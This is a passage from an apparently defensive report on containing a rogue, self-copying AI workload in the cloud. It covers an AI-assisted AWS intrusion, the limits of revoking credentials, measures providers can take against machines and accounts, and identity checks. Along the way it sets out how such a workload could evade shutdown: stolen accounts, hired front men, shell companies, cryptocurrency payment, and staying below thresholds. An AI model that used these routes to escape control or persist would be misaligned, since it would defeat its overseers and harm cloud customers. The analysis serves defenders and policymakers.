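### Nineteen identities in two hours

On November 28, 2025, an intruder used a stolen key to take over an AWS customer's account. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from the account's logs for the security company Sysdig. They believe the intruder used a language model throughout, partly because the code referred to a repository that doesn't exist and the intruder tried to enter accounts with made-up account numbers. A self-propagating workload could take similar steps to keep control of a stolen account,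 though this attack didn't involve one.

The key belonged to a test user, and the customer had left it in a publicly readable storage folder. Within six minutes the intruder had used it to explore the account and assume three existing roles. The test user was not an administrator but had permission to change the code of a Lambda function that ran under a role with administrator rights. The intruder rewrote the function to create a new key for another user and return the key in its output. The intruder first targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator, and later obtained a key for an actual administrator, "frick", eight minutes after the theft.

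Three minutes later the intruder used frick's new key to create another administrator, "backdoor-admin". By then the identities formed a tree:

- The test user, whose key the intruder had stolen
  - Sessions under three existing roles
  - The Lambda function, running with administrator rights
    - A new key for frick, an existing administrator
      - backdoor-admin, a new administrator with credentials of its own

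About an hour in, the intruder created keys for two more existing users, one of whom had full access to Bedrock, and later assumed more roles. Brucato and Clark count 14 sessions under six roles, plus five users, for a total of 19 identities.

Even if the customer had noticed the theft and disabled the test user's key at minute 12, which would have been a very fast response, the intrusion would not have ended. The three role sessions would have continued until they expired. The new key for frick and the backdoor-admin user had no expiry date, and either administrator could have created more users or assumed the roles again.

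Disabling the administrators one at a time might not have worked either, because any remaining administrator could undo the customer's changes. The customer would have had to find every identity the intruder had created or used and block them all at nearly the same time. The logs record which identity created which, but reading them takes time, and the intruder also changed network address with each request, which made related requests harder to connect.

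AWS customers can have each role session carry a "source identity", a label that stays the same when one role assumes another. A single rule can then deny every session descended from the same person or program, which makes it easier to cut off several branches at once. But the customer has to set this up before the attack, and the label would not cover a new user with its own long-lived key.

A service control policy can block an account more thoroughly. The compromised account was one of several in an organization, and an organization can use these policies to limit what an account allows, whatever permissions the account's own administrators have granted. A policy denying all actions would have blocked all the intruder's credentials in the account, including any that nobody had found, but it would also have blocked the customer's legitimate programs there. The intruder tried and failed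 to get into the organization's management account, which sets these policies.

AWS's quarantine might have helped if AWS had found the key first. The policy blocks changes to Lambda code, so it should have prevented the step that gave the intruder administrator access, although the intruder could still have assumed the three roles. Brucato and Clark don't mention a quarantine. In Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, AWS said that its services had "operated as designed" and that the cause was the customer's misconfigured storage. That is a fair account of who was responsible, but it also means that AWS's design let an intruder use one leaked test key to gain 19 identities when a customer had been careless with permissions.

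The intruder's access ended after one hour and 51 minutes. Brucato and Clark don't explain who ended it or how.

### What revocation leaves running

Nine minutes before losing access, the intruder used backdoor-admin to rent a machine with eight AI chips for $32.77 an hour. The intruder shut it down after five minutes, for unknown reasons. If the machine had still been running when access ended, revoking all 19 identities would not have shut it down.

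Revoking an instance's credentials affects a program running there only if the program needs files from the provider's storage service or tries to order another machine. Otherwise the program can keep running until it finishes or somebody stops the machine, because a running instance doesn't depend on the control plane.

The intruder in the Sysdig case seems to have planned for revocation. One of the scripts that Brucato and Clark recovered would have set up a new machine with a web page that let anyone run programs on the machine. The page didn't require an AWS credential, so it would have remained available after the customer revoked every key in the account.

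For this reason, Google Cloud's response plan for leaked credentials includes a separate step in which customers look for unfamiliar machines and accounts and delete any that nobody authorized. A customer who replaces the keys but skips that step may leave the intruder's machines running.

The model company could still halt a replicator that depends on its API by revoking the replicator's API credential. But each existing copy of a replicator that carries its own model weights could keep looking for other credentials and trying to break into other machines until someone turned off the machine it was using or cut its network connection.

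## What can a provider do to machines, accounts and network traffic?

A provider owns the computers, runs the network and keeps the customer records, so it can stop even a workload that no longer needs any credential. Its mildest option is to refuse requests for new machines, and its harshest is to close every account that seems to have the same owner. Harsher measures stop more of the workload, but they do more damage if the provider picks the wrong customer, and some destroy evidence that could lead to other copies.

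| Measure | What it stops | What survives | Can the provider undo it? | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut quotas | Orders above the new limit | Every running machine | Yes, easily | None |
| Isolate a machine | Its network traffic | The program and its disks | Yes, easily | Little, unless the program reacts by erasing itself |
| Null-route an address | Internet traffic to and from that address | The program, and traffic on private addresses | Yes, easily | Signs of whom the machine would have contacted |
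| Pause a machine | The program | Memory and disks | Yes | None, if the pause saves memory |
| Stop a machine | The program | Lasting disks | Yes, but the program may start again too | Memory and temporary disks |
| Delete a machine | That machine, permanently | Backups, disk images, some disks | Only by rebuilding from a copy | Memory and usually the system disk |
| Remove images and data | Rebuilding from those copies | Copies in other accounts or companies | Usually not | Everything removed |
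| Suspend the account | All its machines and requests | Stored data, for a time | Yes, but recovery may take hours | Memory |
| Close linked accounts | The same, in each account found | Accounts not found, and other providers | Yes, until the provider deletes the data | Memory, and later the data |

### Cutting quotas and connections

A quota caps how much a customer can rent at one time, usually by region and type of machine. If an account has twelve machines with AI chips and the provider lowers its quota to twelve, the next order fails and the twelve keep running. An innocent customer might not notice, so lowering the quota is a sensible response to an alarm that is probably false. But it won't stop a workload that spreads by hacking existing machines, or one that can use a second account, which has its own quota.

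A defender can isolate a machine by replacing its firewall rules with ones that block all traffic. Cloud firewalls sit outside the machine, so a program that controls the whole machine can't switch them off from inside. But another copy of the program could restore the connection through the control plane if it had a credential with permission to edit firewall rules.

On AWS, new firewall rules don't always interrupt connections that are already open, so a program that is copying itself elsewhere might finish. AWS has another filter that does cut open connections, but it affects every machine in a whole section of the customer's network.

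Isolation works especially well against an API-dependent replicator, because it cuts the agent off from its model. An isolated weight-carrying replicator can keep running its model but can't act on anything outside the machine.

When a provider null-routes an address, its routers discard all traffic to or from that address. The address can belong to a machine the provider doesn't own, such as a command server at another company, and null-routing it stops the provider's customers' machines from reaching that server. But one public address may serve hundreds of machines in a large firm, and null-routing it would cut them all off. Addresses also return to a shared pool, so a null-route left in place too long may cut off the next customer to receive that address.

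### Pausing, stopping and deleting

Pausing a machine freezes its programs and keeps the contents of its memory. For investigators, this is the best way to halt an AI agent, because memory may hold keys, instructions and recent exchanges with the model that the agent never saved to disk. Cloud providers don't let customers pause every type of machine this way.

Stopping a machine erases its memory but keeps its persistent disks. Many machines also have temporary disks inside the physical computer, which the provider wipes when the machine stops. Machines with AI chips often have large temporary disks, and a replicator might store its model there. If the replicator has set itself to start with the operating system, it will run again when somebody turns the machine back on.

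Stopping machines one by one can also fail because customers can put machines in a group and have the cloud keep a certain number running. The miners in AWS's November 2025 case used such groups. When a defender stops a machine in one, AWS treats it as faulty, deletes it and starts another. The evidence on the old machine is lost, and a copy of the workload is still running. To avoid this, defenders have to turn off the group's replacement function first. They also have to look for scheduled jobs, which could start new machines hours later.

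Deleting a machine on AWS normally deletes its system disk, but disk images remain, and extra disks may too. Anyone with the right permissions can use a surviving image to restart the workload, so a thorough defender also deletes the images and any stored model weights. Copies in other regions have to be deleted separately, and the victim has no control over copies in another customer's account. The defender also needs to check backups, because any made after the break-in may contain the workload.

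### Suspending accounts

Suspending an account is often a provider's surest measure, because the provider doesn't have to find each machine, group and scheduled job first. It also leaves time to correct a mistake. Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and finishes deleting it about 30 days later, although it deletes some stored files much sooner.

Google can stop every resource attached to a billing account by suspending that account. This works better than suspending a user when a workload has spread across several projects billed to the same account, because a project with another active owner keeps running after one user is suspended.

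Accounts with different payment details are harder to connect. The provider can look for a shared phone number, the same unusual disk image or requests from the same IP address. None of these proves common ownership, since a consultancy may manage accounts for dozens of clients. Suspending an account linked by mistake would shut down an innocent business.

### What the contracts allow

Cloud contracts give providers broad permission to act. AWS bans customers from violating the security of any computer or network, and may remove or disable any resource that breaks this rule. Microsoft bans unauthorized access, distributing malware and mining cryptocurrency. Google's October 2025 terms ban customers from mining without the company's written approval and from using several accounts to get around quotas.

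Providers often ask the customer for an explanation before they act. AWS warns that it may block resources or suspend an account if the customer doesn't answer an abuse notice within 24 hours. The internet company Cloudflare sets the same deadline in its *Customer abuse report obligations*. A small firm whose only technician is on holiday may struggle to reply in time, but a program that can order new machines in minutes could add many more before the deadline.

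All three hyperscalers can act sooner if they think it necessary:

| Provider | Usual warning | When it may suspend at once | What may happen to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24 hours to answer an abuse notice | A security risk to AWS or anyone else, possible fraud, or a serious breach of contract | No promise to keep it if AWS terminates the account for cause |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to correct a violation | A threat to its services or customers, a suspected intrusion, a legal duty, or a breach of listed restrictions | Deletion process begins after nine months |
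| Azure | "Reasonable notice" | Whenever Microsoft believes it must | Possible deletion if the problem remains after 60 days |

The AWS customer agreement lets AWS suspend an account "immediately upon notice", so AWS has to tell the customer but doesn't have to wait for a reply. Google's terms set a 24-hour waiting period before suspension for violations of its acceptable-use policy. But they also list any such violation among their restrictions, and a breach of those restrictions permits immediate suspension. Read literally, the terms let Google skip the waiting period.

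The 60-day limit for Azure comes from Microsoft's subscription agreement of March 2019, which also allows Microsoft to suspend free trials without notice. For paying customers, Microsoft promises to suspend only as much of the service as necessary. That rule is sensible for a hacked business but could be weak against a workload whose other parts the provider hasn't found.

These terms cover a workload that opened an account with false details, because AWS can act on possible fraud. They also cover a workload running on a stolen host, because Google can act on suspected intrusion and the AWS agreement makes customers responsible for nearly everything done in their accounts, even by people they never authorized.

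Stopping a workload is harder to justify when a customer runs it willingly and pays the bill. AWS and Microsoft both have clear grounds to act if the workload's copies break into other people's machines. But neither company's acceptable-use policy forbids software simply because it copies itself or has nobody in charge. AWS could argue that such a program poses a security risk. AWS can also end any customer's contract without giving a reason, but only with at least 30 days' notice.

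The terms permit a provider to take certain actions but don't require any of them. A provider that doubts its evidence can wait, even while third parties are complaining about the machine.

### When a provider shuts down the wrong customer

Suspending an account can hurt a customer who is a victim of an attack, even when the provider has detected the attack correctly. Darrow (2016), in *Here's Why Google Shut Down One of Its Cloud Customers*, describes what happened to CareSet, a healthcare research start-up. Google warned the company that one of its systems seemed to be attacking outsiders. CareSet's staff found the email unclear and couldn't open the remedy it linked to. After three days Google suspended the account, and CareSet lost access to its cloud services and archived data for a day.

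Trotter publicly blamed Google's detection system, then admitted that his company's configuration error had let others misuse its machines. Google was right about the attacks, but its response was slow enough to give a self-propagating program three days to spread. The response also cut an innocent company off from its data.

Wrongly deleting a customer's machines is more dangerous than wrongly suspending them. In 2024, Google accidentally deleted the private cloud, a set of machines reserved for one customer, of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members. The fund's copies in another Google region didn't save it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), but a backup at another company allowed service to return after about two weeks. Although Google wasn't trying to contain a rogue workload, the accident is a good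 reason for a provider to delay deletion until it is sure whose data it is deleting.

The clearest recent case involves Railway, which hosts software for more than three million users. On May 19, 2026, an automated Google action suspended Railway's production account along with many others. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the suspension came at 22:20 UTC and Google restored access at 22:29, but the machines were still off and the disks inaccessible. All the disks were back by 23:54. Machines began to recover at about 01:30 the next day, and the outage lasted until about 06:14.

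TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) says that Google's action was part of a response to a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and that Google had warned affected users. But Khanduri and De Arkland say Google contacted no individual customers before the restriction. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google hadn't publicly explained why it flagged Railway.

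Railway had spread its databases across several data centres to survive a failure in any one of them. That didn't help when its account was suspended, because a suspension applies to the whole account, in every data centre. This reach is bad for an innocent customer, but a defender would want it against a rogue workload.

Railway's machines at AWS and in its own data centres kept running. Users lost contact with them only because Railway's network depended on a system at Google to find them. Copies of a rogue workload at other providers might not depend on the suspended account.

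Recovering a closed account can depend on whether the customer can reach somebody at the provider. In *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (2025), the software developer Abdelkader Boudih says that AWS closed his account in July 2025 and that for 20 days support staff did not tell him whether his data still existed. He later reported in *AWS Restored My Account* that he had got it back. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* repeats his explanation that this happened because one employee took up his case. The recovery suggests that a provider's support staff may not know whether data they describe as deleted is really gone.

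In November 2026 Google suspended another developer's account while he was trying to use Antigravity, one of its AI tools. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed its anti-hijacking systems and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". By then the developer's complaint had gone viral, and most customers can't count on that kind of attention.

Google's help pages have promised a reply to appeals within two business days. Jack_Ikard complains in a forum post, *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, that Google kept a hacked project suspended for more than a week. Sidd (2023), an Azure customer, says in *Subscription disabled without explanation* that Microsoft cited only "suspicious activity" and refused to reconsider. Nobody has confirmed either complaint.

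The customer bears most of the cost of a mistake. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an average of $1.85 million an hour for a high-impact business outage. At that rate, an eight-hour outage would cost about $15 million, though a small business would lose far less. The AWS customer agreement excludes liability for lost profits and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. It also denies customers service credits, AWS's usual compensation for downtime, while they are suspended.

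A provider can still lose business. TechRadar cites a report that Railway spends at least $10 million a year with Google, and Railway now plans to keep Google's services only as a backup for the systems that carry its customers' traffic. The risk of losing such customers gives a provider a reason to hesitate, which would also benefit a rogue workload that looked like a large, legitimate customer.

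### An order of actions for one infected account

Suppose a furniture shop runs its website on one rented machine. A rogue workload breaks in, finds an administrator's key and orders six machines with AI chips. It puts them in a group that replaces any machine that fails, and saves a disk image of itself. An abuse report leads the provider to one of the six, and the shop's owner confirms she didn't order them.

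The provider can immediately lower the account's quota to its current use, since this destroys nothing. It could then work with the owner in this order:

1. Preserve evidence. Turn off the group's replacement function, save the account's logs outside the account, copy the disks of all seven machines and pause at least one of the six with its memory intact.
2. Isolate all seven machines, including the web server.
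3. Revoke the stolen key, any sessions created with it and any new identities.
4. Remove the group, the six machines, the disk image and any unfamiliar scheduled jobs. Rebuild the website from a backup that predates the break-in.
5. Search for linked accounts, using the saved disks and logs.

The provider should collect evidence first because the later steps destroy it, and because a program might erase its files when it loses its connection. But the workload can keep spreading during copying, and another infected company is a greater loss than a missing disk copy. The provider should therefore set a short time limit, perhaps five minutes, and isolate any machine it hasn't finished copying by then.

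The provider should isolate the workload's machines before revoking its credentials, because a failed request may alert the workload that it has been found. If its machines are still online, it can then switch to another credential or copy itself elsewhere. Revocation should still follow quickly, because a copy outside the account could be using the same credentials. If the logs show that this is happening, the provider should do both at the same time.

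Isolating the infected web server takes the shop offline until the owner has a clean replacement. She may reasonably object, especially on a busy Saturday, but while the server stays online, the workload can still use it to reach other machines.

If the provider deleted the six machines before revoking the key, the workload could order six more. If it deleted them but left the group running, the cloud would replace them. Google's instructions for customers with leaked credentials also put revocation before deletion. They begin with a review of the account's activity but don't include isolating machines or copying disks. That may be enough for a customer who wants to stop the charges, but a provider needs the disks to look for other copies.

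The provider can start searching for other copies as soon as it has the first one. The saved image might match one in another customer's account, and the logs might show addresses that other accounts have used. If the provider quickly finds three more accounts, it should isolate their machines at the same time, because acting against one could warn the others. But it shouldn't wait for a complete list, since the workload may be opening accounts faster than investigators can find them.

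If the workload had opened the original account itself, the provider would have no legitimate customer to protect. The provider could save the disks and memory, then suspend the whole account, which would stop the machines and block the account's credentials in one action. It should keep the saved data, which might be its only lead to accounts the workload had opened under other names.

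## Can identity checks stop a rogue workload from renting computers?

Closing an account does little good if the workload can open another the same afternoon. Human attackers already move quickly to replacement machines after an attack, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

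In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a cloud provider verifies who a customer is before or while serving them, as banks must. The check is meant to make it harder for a rogue workload to get another account. It matters most when the workload opens its own account. If the workload breaks into someone else's account, the provider has already accepted the real customer and has little reason to check again.

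### What providers ask of a new customer

Providers collect much more information about their customers than they verify. When the Commerce Department asked about current practice in 2021, commenters said that providers had no uniform set of questions but normally required an email address and a payment method. AWS's standard sign-up also requires a phone number and a billing address, but not an identity document.

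*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) drew on the privacy policies of the three hyperscalers and of CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda, three smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Between them, these providers collected legal names, phone numbers, bank and card details, tax numbers and government identity documents, as well as the IP addresses, devices and time zones from which customers logged in. Any one provider may not have collected all of this from every customer.

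Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the identifying information. Records of what a customer rented, and for how long, are far harder to falsify because the provider creates them. So a provider may know exactly how many hours of chip time an account has used but not who used them.

Providers check customers more strictly on larger orders for AI chips, partly because they want to be paid. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already do something like a KYC check. A workload placing such an order would probably have to pass for a company with a credit history and someone to sign the contract.

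Customers can place smaller orders without talking to anyone at the provider. In the Sysdig case, the intruder, working from an established customer's account, rented a machine with eight AI chips for $32.77 an hour by sending a request to the control plane. A new customer might have to ask for a higher quota first, and the employee who reviews that request may be the first person at the provider to look at the account.

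### A threshold meant for the largest AI developers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They mainly wanted to help officials oversee AI developers and keep powerful chips from foreign militaries. But a footnote considers an AI model that is close to a rogue workload, behaving like a computer worm and looking for more machines to copy itself onto. Egan and Heim write that providers should make sure such customers are legitimate legal entities.

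The scheme would work in steps:

1. The provider calculates how much computing a customer has used, from the type of chip and the hours billed.
2. It compares the total with a threshold, initially the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%.
3. A customer approaching the threshold supplies proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. It also names its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, with their birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers.
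4. The provider checks these details against government registries and sanctions lists, asks what the computing is for, and reports high-risk customers to the government.
5. If the customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider cuts off access.

Some of these checks could expose a rogue workload. For example, Egan and Heim suggest treating an unclear source of funds as a warning sign, and a program paying with stolen money would struggle to show a legitimate source.

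However, most rogue workloads would never reach the threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. A workload would have to run about 170 eight-chip machines for a year to spend that much at the price in the Sysdig case. The comparison is rough because the threshold is measured in calculations, not dollars. Egan and Heim deliberately set the threshold high to spare smaller customers the paperwork, and a rogue workload below it would also be exempt.

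Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024, arguing that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a worm. They rate closing an account as "highly feasible" but say providers can't currently block a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. A provider could therefore close a rogue workload's account and then accept it again under another name.

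### The Commerce Department's proposal

The proposed rule of January 2024 had no such threshold and covered every cloud account, including free trials. It was based on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on foreign hackers and one from October 2023 on AI.

Each US provider would have had to write a customer identification program and collect, at a minimum, every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would also have had to verify the identity of any foreign customer, using documents or other evidence, until it had a reasonable belief about who they were. The same would have applied to any foreign owner with at least a 25% stake or substantial control.

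The program would have had to include steps for failed verification, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. US providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security left national identity numbers out of its proposed customer identification requirements because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Providers with a good program against abuse could apply for an exemption. Some commenters had already predicted that skilled attackers would get past any identity check.

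The biggest gap for stopping a rogue workload was that providers would have recorded US customers' details but would not have had to verify them. A workload could have avoided verification by claiming to be a US business. The gap followed from the 2021 order, which dealt with foreign attackers. The Bureau seems to have seen the problem, since it asked the public whether the required details would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

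### What became of the proposals

The public comment period closed on April 29, 2024. The Commerce Department does not appear to have adopted the rule or formally withdrawn it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025, which undercut the parts of the proposal about training large models.

That proposal partly resembled Egan and Heim's scheme, since it would have required reports on large training runs by foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to cover American customers who use computing on that scale as well, but that doesn't appear to have become law either.

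KYC checks have instead entered US rules through controls on chip exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China and Macau. One condition is that the buyer runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

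A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in third countries.

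This rule depends on where a customer's parent company is and how much computing it receives, not on whether anyone is responsible for the software. It therefore covers a large Chinese company with a well-known owner but not a rogue workload posing as a Canadian design studio. The rule might still help by accident, because a data centre has to identify its large customers to comply, and investigators could use those records later.

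| | KYC scheme of 2023 | Commerce proposal of 2024 | Chip rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Oversee developers of leading AI models | Track foreign hackers and AI training | Keep advanced computing from China and other embargoed countries |
| Whose identity matters | Customers near a very high threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Companies with headquarters or a parent in those countries |
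| A small rogue workload with a false American name | Below the threshold | Details recorded but not verified | Not covered |
| Outcome | Partly reflected in the 2024 proposal | Apparently never adopted | In force |

### How one man obtained $3.5 million of computing

A customer with a false story can obtain a large amount of computing. From about January to August 2021, a Nebraska man named Charles O. Parks III obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known cloud providers without paying for it. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency.

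The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York says in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* that Parks registered "numerous accounts" under various names, companies and email addresses, but it gives no exact number. Some of the email addresses belonged to companies he actually ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC.

The providers asked Parks about his unusual data use and growing unpaid bills, but he put them off. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, although he had no such company and no students. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he also persuaded the providers to raise his service levels and let him pay later. Human review is supposed to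 get stricter as an order grows, but it didn't stop him from getting more machines.

Police arrested Parks on April 13, 2024, more than two and a half years after the fraud ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

At the price in the Sysdig case, $3.5 million would keep about 18 eight-chip machines running for the full eight months. A replicator that carries model weights could do a lot with that. Neither the 2023 scheme nor the 2024 proposal would clearly have required the providers to verify Parks, because the computing he used was worth less than a tenth of what GPT-4 cost to train and he lived in the United States.

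A check on who owned each account might have stopped Parks sooner. It could have shown that several apparently separate customers were one man who didn't pay his bills. Identifying him would also have helped because the police could find and arrest him. If a workload had made up fake customers, there would have been nobody to arrest or to deter with the threat of prison.

Parks relied on persuasion, but the PurpleUrchin operation automatically opened large numbers of free accounts and mined cryptocurrency on them. A payment check can't stop this if the provider doesn't ask for payment. Free accounts seldom include AI chips, so the method would suit a replicator that uses a model through an API much better than one that has to run its own model.

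### Why an imperfect check can still help

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent that earns its own money, rents computers and copies itself can persist once it starts new copies faster than defenders remove them. Identity checks slow down the copying, and better detection speeds up the removal.

Suppose a workload has ten copies. Each opens a new account every two days on average, and the providers take five days on average to find and remove a copy. Each copy produces 0.5 new copies a day and is removed at a rate of 0.2 a day, so the workload grows to about 200 copies in ten days. If an identity check turned away four out of five applications, each copy would produce 0.1 new copies a day, and about four copies would be left after ten days.

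These numbers are invented, but they show that a check can be useful even if it wrongly accepts one applicant in five. But the workload could respond by applying five times as often. The check therefore works best if each attempt uses up something the workload can't easily replace, such as a payment card or an identity document, rather than an email address, which it can replace with almost no effort.

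Identity checks also help after a provider has found the workload. If twelve accounts share a document, card or owner, the provider has good grounds to investigate them all. A shared identity detail is much better evidence than a shared disk image or IP address. Even a forged passport can be a lead, because someone may have sold it.

Identity checks would help more if providers shared information about customers who split their orders among several companies, as Egan and Heim suggest. US competition law may restrict this, although regulators have said that companies may share information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

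### Stolen accounts, front men and shell companies

A rogue workload can avoid identity checks entirely by using a stolen account. Many leaked AWS keys still work, and a workload using one would inherit the account owner's reputation and payment history. If providers made sign-up harder, workloads and criminals would probably make more use of stolen accounts, which cryptocurrency miners already use.

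A workload with money could also pay a person to open an account. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform through which AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. The person would show a real passport and perhaps pass a video call, so the workload would not need to fake either. They might not know what the account was for. But the provider would have someone to question, who might be frightened enough to help close the account.

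Shell companies, which exist on paper to hide their owners, cause similar trouble. Egan and Heim note that shell companies have made it hard for the US Treasury to enforce money laundering rules, even though banks have decades of experience with KYC checks. A provider could ask who is behind a company, but it would have to verify the answer.

Banks have also had trouble with thresholds. When the US government required them to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring that Congress later made a crime. A self-propagating workload might stay below a threshold without any deliberate splitting, because each copy could rent its own machine from its own account.

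### Paying with cryptocurrency

A workload without a bank account could use a cryptocurrency wallet, since whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money and needs no legal identity. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models. They add that cloud services that rent machines for cryptocurrency are emerging.

A provider that accepts cryptocurrency can still ask for a passport, but it can't rely on the identity checks that card companies and banks have usually run. If it doesn't ask for identification, it knows only the customer's wallet and network address.

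Qu and colleagues think an agent becomes much harder to stop when it can move its files and keys to a new provider and carry on without human help. Money alone isn't enough, because a well-funded agent with only one host, or one account tied to an identity, still stops when somebody shuts that host or account down. Once agents can move, they argue, control by cloud companies and governments affects their "prevalence, not existence", because they can spread across providers and countries.

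Identity checks seem unlikely to eliminate an agent that needs only a cheap machine, since one careless provider would be enough to keep a copy alive. A replicator that carries its own model weights is easier to confine, because the careless provider must also have spare AI chips. Limiting the number of copies is still useful, because tens of thousands at the hyperscalers could be a disaster, while a few at one small hosting company are a nuisance.

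Agents also have to earn what they spend. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for six hours on the eight-chip machine in the Sysdig case. But they also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. The same $200 would cover a week of running it, at about $168.

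Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. But agents have improved greatly since then, and a rogue workload could steal what it needs instead of earning money, so providers shouldn't count on a lack of money to stop it.

### Who pays for stricter checks

Identity checks are expensive when they apply to everyone. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies worldwide spent $274.1 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime, including know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They expect their scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a handful of very large customers. These customers are mostly companies, and Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR protect individuals more strongly than businesses.

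Extending the checks to small customers would catch more rogue workloads but would affect many more innocent people. A student renting a small server for a week would have to hand over a passport, and the provider would have to protect many passport scans from thieves. Some legitimate customers would fail the check. The Commerce proposal would have required providers to offer them a remedy, and to help people whose stolen details someone had used to open an account.

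Egan and Heim worry that if the United States alone tightens its rules, customers who value privacy will move to countries with looser ones. A rogue workload would have even less to keep it in the United States, since it has no office, staff or local customers.

Providers may not check identities carefully unless somebody makes them, because each rejected applicant is lost business. US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

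Egan and Heim suggest light checks on all cloud customers and thorough ones on the largest users of AI chips. For rogue workloads, it would make sense to add a level in between, with a proper identity check when a new customer first asks to rent AI chips. This check would not affect the student with the small server, but it would apply to a weight-carrying replicator while it still had only a few machines. It would miss an API-dependent replicator, which can run without AI chips of its own. The company selling that replicator access to the model is in a better position to ask who the customer is.

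## How have providers fared against cryptojacking?

Cloud providers have fought cryptojacking for years, and it resembles a rogue workload more closely than most threats they know. A mining program earns a little cryptocurrency for every hour it runs, so attackers who pay nothing for computers profit from each extra machine and each extra hour the program stays on it. Attackers have therefore automated finding machines and installing miners, and some of their programs spread by themselves. When Google (2021) examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud, attackers had used 86% of them for mining and 10% to scan the internet for other vulnerable systems.

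Unlike a rogue workload, a mining campaign has an operator who collects the money. But the operator won't help get rid of the software, so the provider and the victim still have to find and remove it themselves.

### TeamTNT's worm

In May 2020, researchers spotted a worm that spread through Docker, a tool for running programs in self-contained packages called containers. According to Help Net Security's *Updated cryptojacking worm steals AWS credentials*, the worm scanned for machines whose owners had left Docker's control interface open to the internet. On each, it started a container containing a miner and a program for flooding websites with traffic. It also deleted other criminals' miners, which would have competed for the processor.

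By August the group behind the worm, TeamTNT, had updated it to steal AWS credentials. Cado Security's *Team TNT* called it the first worm the company had seen do this. Threatpost's *AWS Cryptojacking Worm Spreads Through the Cloud* describes the worm logging in with the stolen credentials to install more miners. But Bisson (2020) reports that TeamTNT hadn't used them when Cado last analysed the worm, either because the attackers were reviewing them first or because their automation was broken. If Cado was right, revoking the credentials would have protected the victims' accounts without slowing the worm, which was spreading through open Docker machines.

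Cado found at least 119 infected systems. Nobody seems to have published the victims' losses.

TeamTNT made the worm hard to remove by installing a backdoor, a tool that cleaned the machine's logs, and a rootkit, which hides programs from the machine's owner. According to SensorsTechForum, the worm also contained code for stopping Alibaba Cloud's security tools, copied from an older worm called Kinsing. Any security tool that runs inside the customer's machine is vulnerable to being stopped this way.

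The worm was easy to identify because it printed TeamTNT's name on the screen when it first ran. Even so, Trend Micro's *TeamTNT Continues Attack on the Cloud, Targets AWS Credentials* shows that the group was still stealing credentials in 2021. There seems to be no public record of a provider ending the campaign.

### AMBERSQUID and the services nobody watched

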